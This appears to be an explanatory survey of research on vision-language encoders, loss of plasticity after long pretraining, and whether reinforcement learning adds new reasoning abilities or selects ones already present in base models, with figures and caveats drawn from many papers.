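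Conclusions about individual patterns are uncertain because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, a single pair changes a score by 6.67 percentage points. Tong and colleagues count viewpoint among the seven patterns that scale did not fix, but the two original CLIP models matched 2 and 5 of the viewpoint pairs, and three newer models each matched 8.

The patterns that were hard for CLIP were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use its encoder, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the encoder being a bottleneck, but some patterns may be harder for any model. Also, two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 are not identical, so later layers might still be able to tell them apart.

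### What CLIP's encoder retains

CLIP matches images with captions using one summary vector per image, and Tong and colleagues compared these vectors. LLaVA-1.5's language model instead receives a separate vector for each of an image's 576 patches, and these can differ between two images even when their summary vectors are nearly the same.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, gave CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 the same matching tests. The comparison is clean because LLaVA-1.5 contains CLIP's encoder with its weights unchanged. One test uses pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

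| System | Single photographs correct | Both in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with patch vectors | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with the summary vector only | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

CLIP's encoder kept the difference between the two photographs in a pair, since LLaVA-1.5 got 93% of the pairs right. Yet CLIP's two scores imply that it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs, as it would have if the encoder had erased the difference. The retrained versions suggest that LLaVA-1.5 found the difference in the patches. They do not prove that the summary lacks it, because the language model may only have failed to learn how to extract it from there.

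On MMVP, converted to the same matching format, CLIP got 14% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36%. A system that joined the same frozen encoder to a Llama 3 language model got 50%. Much of CLIP's failure therefore came from poor use of information its encoder had captured, although some of the details that all three systems missed may be absent from the encoder's output.

Li, Koh and Du also converted LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-style matcher that produces one vector per image. It matched 95.1% of the left-right pairs correctly when the prompt included the question and none when it did not. CLIP always encodes an image without the question, so its one vector has to work for any question that might follow.

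### Loss and compensation after the encoder

Information can also disappear in the connector. *Lost in Embeddings* measured this in three models, first by listing each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. Roughly 40% to 60% of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. These changes don't necessarily mean that information was lost, since stretching a map in one direction also changes which towns are closest together without removing any. In Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers had continued to train the encoder, the connector's output was better than its input for finding photographs of the same bird species. The top five results included a correct match for 26% of photographs, compared with 12% before the connector.

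The team then trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connector's. On photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA tended to be less accurate when the patches relevant to the question were hard to reconstruct. Asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered 18 instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten that the network reconstructed worst. The team acknowledges that a poor reconstruction may be due to the reconstructing network rather than the connector. LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it takes in, so it doesn't have to discard anything, while Idefics2's outputs only about 40% as many as it takes in.

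Later layers can sometimes appear to restore what an encoder failed to supply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLaVA-type models identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, from the image patches that show the part. An ear is easier to recognise with the rest of the cat in view, so they blocked the flow of information between the ear's patches and the others. Identification collapsed when they blocked it in both the encoder and the language model. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered most of the loss, and smaller models recovered less.

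This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The encoder still passed on vectors for the rest of the cat, and the language model itself combined them with the ear's patches. Recovery was almost complete when Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, and it got worse as they blocked more. They conclude that the first six layers do visual processing that the language model cannot replace. But blocking those six as well as the other 18 made almost no further difference, which suggests that the middle layers do this processing instead.

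### Information that the language model does not use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct read-outs of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The read-outs did far better than the full models, which performed near chance. Classifiers trained on each layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information was not lost on the way through the model. Fine-tuning the language model also helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector.

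Models show a similar gap when counting. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of four models while the models counted up to nine objects. The classifiers could often recover the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong. Asking a model to try again whenever a classifier predicted an error raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. The team also improved accuracy by shifting the internal activity from the wrong count towards the right one. This is weaker evidence that the model had the right count, because the experimenters supplied that count and the same method might have made the model give any number they chose.

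*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models often attend to the right part of an image even when they answer wrongly, and that highlighting this part improves accuracy without training.

One possible reason is that image and text reach the language model at different stages of processing. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) studies the "modality gap", the separation between image and text representations and models' weaker use of images. A pretrained encoder has already extracted much of a picture's content before the language model receives it, whereas the words arrive with little context. The paper proposes that early layers therefore process mainly the text and leave the image for later layers.

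In their main experiment, on the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, they copied the activity at the image positions from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The output hardly changed, while doing the same at the text positions changed it drastically. They infer that the image information stays intact and mostly unused until the end of the network. However, the output would also hardly change if the model had already moved the information it needed from the image positions to the text positions. Switching off the attention heads that attended most to the image lowered caption accuracy from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. The experiments used small samples, mostly 100 to 200 images, and the team did not retrain a model to test its explanation.

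Late use of the image could affect how well a model uses its inherited abilities. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. To recall a fact about something in a picture, a model must first recognise it, and Shanbhag and colleagues describe this recognition as coming too late for the early layers that handle recall. The language model would then still have the knowledge but be unable to use it when given a picture.

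### Remedies

Newer models do much better on CLIP-blind pairs. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) reports MMVP scores of 86.33% for GPT-5 and 80% for Qwen3-VL-32B. These must be percentages of single questions, because 86.33% is 259 of 300 questions but not a whole number of the 150 pairs. GPT-5 therefore got both questions right in 109 to 129 pairs, or 73% to 86%. These models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their encoders, language models and training data, so we can't tell from the scores which change helped.

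In principle, the remedies differ in whether they can restore a detail that a frozen encoder discards.

| Remedy | Can it restore the detail? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the connector or language model | No, it can only improve read-out |
| Highlighting part of the image, or asking again | No, it can only improve read-out |
| Adding a second encoder | Yes, if the second encoder keeps the detail |
| Unfreezing the encoder | Yes, if the detail reaches the encoder and the training data require it |
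| Training all parts together | Yes, under the same conditions |

If the language model receives the outputs of two encoders side by side, two images collide only if they collide in both encoders. Tong and colleagues tried this by alternating vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. The original LLaVA rose from 5.5% to 16.7% on MMVP, but LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%. These gains are small given that the test favoured DINOv2, since the team had chosen image pairs that it separates. Using DINOv2 alone in the original LLaVA gave 13.4% and made the model worse at following instructions. Li, Koh and Du improved LLaVA-1.5 by about 6% without a second encoder, by giving the image more weight when the model chose its words.

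How an encoder arranges information seems to matter, in addition to how much it keeps. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 frozen encoders with three small language models. A simple classifier's results on an encoder's output predicted the finished systems' performance only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.59. A measure of how much the encoder and the language model agree on which items are similar predicted performance much better, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.90.

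An unfrozen encoder can recover a lost distinction, but it will not necessarily do so. When Li, Koh and Du unfroze SigLIP, a CLIP-like encoder, and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-1.5's data, its spatial matching did not improve. That training still compared summary vectors, so it may have provided little signal for changing the encoder. Training all parts together, as Alibaba did for most of Qwen3-VL's training, uses errors in the final answers to adjust the encoder directly. Even then, the system cannot use details missing from its input. If the software shrinks a photograph until the small print is illegible, the developers have to change the input size, because retraining cannot restore the print.

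## When pretraining makes later learning harder

Unfreezing an inherited component removes the strict limit, because training can then change every weight. But pretraining can still leave a network hard to train further. Researchers often call this a loss of plasticity, where plasticity is the network's ability to learn from further training, though they use the term for several different measurements.

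Suppose a developer takes a model pretrained on English text and fine-tunes it to write Python. The model might need more steps to reach a given score than it would from another starting point. It might level off at a lower score, however long it trains. Or it might learn Python well but lose more of its English, which researchers call forgetting. Slow learning and a low final score both suggest that the network has become hard to change, whereas forgetting suggests that the new training changed it too much.

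Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues reported early on that pretraining could lower a language model's final score, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). Pretraining on text usually helped their models learn Python, but the smallest models did better without pretraining when they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. The paper calls this effect "ossification", and *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in models of molecules.

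### Overtrained language models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on the same example responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates (step sizes) and kept the one that gave the best instruction-following. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it performed worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on school science questions, which put it level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

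Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss is only 2% or 3%. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, using LLaVA's recipe, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores while some of the text scores got worse. In that case, longer pretraining made the models forget more but did not make them worse at learning the new task.

The team's explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They tested this on models of 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Pretraining also improves a model less and less as it goes on, so beyond some point the growing damage outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.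 Even when the team chose the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining worsened predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. It worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two of the six.

Their theoretical model is a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose a feature has strength $\sigma$ in the pretraining task and $\tau$ in the new one. Learning it in pretraining lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$. Fine-tuning then moves its strength to $\tau$, which raises the pretraining loss by

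$$(\tau - \sigma)^2$$

If $\tau$ is more than twice $\sigma$, the damage exceeds the original gain. For example, a feature with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$ gains 0.01 in pretraining and loses 0.04 in fine-tuning. A network that stopped pretraining before it learned the feature would avoid this damage, but only because a feature that starts at zero stays at zero in this model, so the network would also learn less of the new task.

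### Why sensitivity grows

Late in pretraining the slope of the loss is small, so the damage from a change $\Delta$ in the weights depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the increase in pretraining loss as approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\,\kappa$$

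where $\kappa$ is the curvature, or sharpness, in the direction of $\Delta$. Doubling the sharpness doubles the damage, and so does moving the weights about 40% further. The formula is only a rough guide. It usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning in the experiments by Watts and colleagues, while Springer and colleagues found that it underestimated the damage from large changes.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining more to the learning rate schedule than to the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate $\eta$ towards the end of pretraining, which improves the base model. In a valley of the loss with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is above $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last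 and training leaves the valley. Lowering $\eta$ therefore lets training settle in sharper valleys.

In two models pretrained mostly at a constant learning rate, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose quickly. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without lowering the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, the models with a constant rate were on average 1.7 and 0.8 points behind the best alternative, respectively. After fine-tuning, they were 0.3 and 1.1 points ahead. These gains are small, and the averages after fine-tuning cover only three benchmarks, but the results support the idea that the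 learning rate schedule matters.

The schedule is probably not the whole cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of more tokens.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

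Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. But *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) cites the same overtraining results as a case of plasticity loss. That paper's own experiment measures how quickly a model learns.

They trained GPT-style models, with 5 to 314 million parameters outside the vocabulary table, on eight languages in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens before the next began, and the cycle then repeated with fresh text, up to 48 times. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it. They recorded the area under the copy's loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text, which is smaller if the loss falls sooner.

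Models with more than about 50 million parameters at first got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages had taught them something useful. Every model eventually got worse. The two smallest started to decline straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The turning point fits the law

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and $P$ the number of parameters. Because the exponent is below 1, a model ten times as large lasts only about 6.7 times as long. Scale delays the decline without preventing it.

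The law predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found overtraining in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens and none in a 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured speed of learning, while Springer and colleagues mostly measured final scores and forgetting. The GPT-style models trained at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate cannot explain their decline.

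Three small models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages is not the only cause. The decline was slow, though. The 27-million-parameter model needed 475 billion tokens of the mixture, or over 17,000 per parameter, before it learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had at the first test. Yano and colleagues put recent production models at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The experiment also compares each model with an earlier version of itself, so a decline doesn't mean that the model would learn Vietnamese faster from random weights.

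The team looked inside the networks for a cause and found several changes, but none matched the decline in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. Yet the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, showed no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

### From addition to subtraction

An experiment on much smaller networks shows more clearly how inherited structure can slow learning. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 31, as on a 31-hour clock, so that 20 + 15 = 4. The networks all learned the same method, which was to represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles, but the circuits that carried it out used different numbers of neurons.

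With the usual training rule, some neurons receive much smaller gradients than others. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, then reduces those neurons' weights to almost zero. The resulting circuit was concentrated: it used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer and left about 85 nearly unused. Rescaling the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer produced distributed circuits, which used the equivalent of 254 neurons.

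The team then retrained each network on a new operation, with every weight free to change. The table gives the average number of passes through the training data before the network solved 90% of unseen problems.

| New operation | From a concentrated circuit | From a distributed circuit | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |
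| Addition, then adding 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |

Subtraction needs the same angles as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated circuit more than halved the training time. The distributed circuit gave no benefit, as its 130 extra passes are within the normal variation between runs. Multiplication does not use these angles, and every pretrained network learned it more slowly than a new network. Adding 7 to the sum only changes which answer goes with each sum, so both circuits gave a large head start.

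Someone who tested these networks on addition, or even worked out the method they used, could not have predicted how fast they would learn subtraction. The distributed networks were slightly less accurate at addition (97.6% compared with 99.8%), but this is unlikely to explain the difference in learning speed. When the team continued training copies of the same finished network under each rule, the copies whose circuits became distributed needed 1,052 passes to learn subtraction, while the others needed 608.

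Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons. Deleting them left its accuracy at addition unchanged but raised its time to learn subtraction from 652 passes to 1,204, about two thirds of the way to the distributed network's 1,480 in that set of runs. The neurons had apparently served as spare capacity. Researchers, including Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, more often treat inactive units as a symptom of lost plasticity. Whether inactive units help or hinder later learning may depend on whether they still receive a gradient. Once deleted, these neurons received none, so training could not bring them back.

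All of the networks learned multiplication, so the inherited circuit biased their learning but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining lowered the final score, because timing stopped at 90%. The networks were also tiny and learned from fewer than a thousand possible problems, and a language model's spare capacity may work quite differently.

### Data and learning rates in practice

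Some real models have probably had enough pretraining for these effects to matter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer and colleagues, and the law from the Vietnamese experiment would put its turning point at roughly 10 trillion. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which would be far short of its turning point at around 30 trillion. Both predictions extrapolate the law to models at least 25 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. The risk seems greatest for small models that developers train for a very long time so that they are cheap to run.

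A poor choice of learning rate cannot explain the overtraining in OLMo-1B, because Springer and colleagues picked the best of seven learning rates for each checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues found, however, that smaller learning rates reduce forgetting. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters until they fitted the fine-tuning examples equally well. Models trained with smaller learning rates kept more of their general ability, and their internal representations changed less, as in lazy learning. The researchers did not measure how well the models handled unseen examples of the task. Springer and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate sometimes protected old abilities only by worsening performance on the new task.

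Choosing a step size therefore involves the same trade-off as in the box experiments, where small steps left the shortcut in place and large ones damaged useful features. The choice is harder with an overtrained model because each change reduces its abilities more, which is a different problem from the model being hard to change.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Watts and colleagues say that the effect of sharpness on reinforcement learning is an open question.

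### Preserving and restoring plasticity

Developers can prevent some of the damage during pretraining, often while making the base model only slightly worse. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including one safety task, and measured plasticity by the final score on each. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the standard weight decay of 0.1 produced the best base model of the values tried, but 0.3 produced the highest average score on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

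Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which targets curvature directly. At each step, the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Training therefore favours regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so the team used it only for a final 50 billion tokens on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. The model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary recipe. It lost 31% less of its general ability than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35% less after instruction tuning, but no less after fine-tuning on music data.

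Methods for restoring plasticity to a model that has already lost it are less well tested. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list methods from earlier work that reset inactive units to fresh random weights, or shrink all the weights and add noise, but they did not try these on their own models. Adding noise could also harm an overtrained language model, since Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise grows with longer pretraining.

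## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects inherited ones

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on solutions it would never have written. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so what the model can learn depends more directly on what it inherits. A model that solves many more mathematics problems after reinforcement learning may have gained a new ability or learned to do reliably what its base model did only occasionally.

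### Why failing every attempt teaches nothing

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Developers add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ so that the division still works.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model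 most needs to learn from are therefore the ones that give it no signal.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. If its success rate is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 will contain a success.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model adds another dependence on inheritance. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the best result that training with this penalty could reach:

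$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before training, $R(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A success rate of 1% would rise to 60%, but a rate of one in a million would rise to only 0.015%.

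Reinforcement learning could not raise the probability of a response that started at exactly zero, but a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so no response is strictly impossible. In this sense, pretraining biases reinforcement learning without strictly limiting it, though the bias can be strong enough to look like a limit.

### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

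Researchers try to separate reliability from ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 92%. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt (pass@1) to 60%. The trained model usually succeeds on its first attempt, but the base model would probably have found the answer within 256, so the gain may only be in reliability.

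Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts, then after training always solve 70 of them and never solve the other 30. Pass@1 would rise from 2% to 70%, while pass@256 would fall from 99% to 70%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and problems with pictures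 gave similar results.

When Yue and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. They conclude that the base model limits the reasoning its trained version can do.

They also make the stronger claim that the base model could already produce all the trained model's lines of reasoning, but the evidence for this is thinner. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's written solutions, but the team checked this on only two problems.

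A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. The base model's weights could therefore support better reasoning than reinforcement learning had produced.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model failed them when it always chose the most likely next token, but when it sampled its answers at random, it solved each one within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Much of the gain from short training came from learning the required answer format. Training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped also improved the model's reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0%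 to 40.8% under lenient marking.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of producing the right answer within 256 attempts and a 98% chance within 4,096. Models don't guess evenly, but base models tend to give more varied answers than trained ones, so lucky guesses probably help them more as the number of attempts grows.

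To check whether models were reaching correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck does not seem to explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

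A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Yue and colleagues also used a common sampling method that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This excluded some solutions that a base model could otherwise have written.

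Success in one of 256 attempts is not always useful. A programmer can run 256 programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but a student with 256 different answers to a homework problem has to work out which is right.

### Training for longer

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that much longer reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Their recipe keeps the drift penalty but periodically resets the model that drift is measured from. In the formula above, each reset replaces $p_0$ with the improved model. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ could in principle raise a success rate of one in a million to about 2%, if training ever sampled the successes it needed.

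Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the released 1.5-billion-parameter models on 3,404 questions. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. These are the results for the second version:

| | Base model solved it | Base model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL model solved it | 2,388 | 48 |
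| ProRL model never solved it | 175 | 793 |

Chance accounts for some of the 48 gains and 175 losses. Suppose two models each average one correct answer to a question in the number of attempts the test allows. Each has a 63% chance of solving it during the test, so the question has a 23% chance of looking like a gain and the same chance of looking like a loss. But chance should produce gains and losses about equally often, so it cannot explain why there were over three times as many losses as gains.

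But the base model had also solved far more questions than it had left unsolved. The ProRL model failed on 7% of the questions that the base model had solved, and it solved 6% of those that the base model had never solved. Prolonged training therefore seems to have enabled the model to solve some new questions but made it fail on others that it could solve before.

Results varied a lot between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%. On three other tasks, it was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

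Further training does not always cause the losses. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored much higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

### Adding a few worked solutions

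Cai and colleagues tried to give the model a signal on problems it always failed. They had each model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only with difficulty and ten that it had not solved, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these. Next, they applied reinforcement learning on problems chosen to be hard for the model but mostly within its reach. They repeated this cycle three times.

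Across five models, training that combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher's solutions added outside information, the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning can make such gains alone. It suggests that a small amount of help may be enough to start the process.

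Some of the base models' scores also look suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, while a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 83.3% in tests by Wu and colleagues. If the test settings lowered the larger model's score, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish or format its answers.

### Building shortcuts from inherited steps

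To tell whether a strategy is new, researchers need to know what pretraining contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining data by inventing a small grammar and training a Transformer on it from scratch. Each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The data consisted of chains of random steps, each applying only one rule, either forward or in reverse.

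During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long word to one target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format. Applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the limit on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels with 16 attempts, although its training had included only the three easier levels. During training, it first got better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500.

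This result may depend on the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems by applying one rule at a time. It may therefore have been able to reduce a word before reinforcement learning taught it the shortcuts.

The experiment also shows why a base model's pass@k does not determine what a long training run can achieve. Training changes which answers the model produces, and the model then learns from those answers. Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps, each with a 1% chance. The base model would complete all four only once in a hundred million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its chance to 90%, the model completes all four 66% of the time.

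Comparing failures with successes also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a mistake that happens to do no harm, and training on that attempt teaches the model the mistake too. GRPO instead lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same problem.

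Pretraining still strongly influenced which strategies emerged. Shortcuts appeared earlier when pretraining contained long runs of consecutive reductions. In a control where reductions were about as common overall but less often consecutive, shortcuts developed much less. Reinforcement learning could compress consecutive reductions only after the model had been trained on them.

The team then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first used supervised examples to train the model to remove one gate at a time. On circuits too long for that method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of the nine circuits where the team checked for it, the model also correctly used a shortcut that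 training had never required.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the points in a solution where reinforcement learning makes a difference. They compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with a copy trained with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In the next experiment, the base model wrote the solutions while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models' likeliest next tokens differed, the base model had to use the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. Since the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, 4% is still about 250 tokens per solution from the trained model, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

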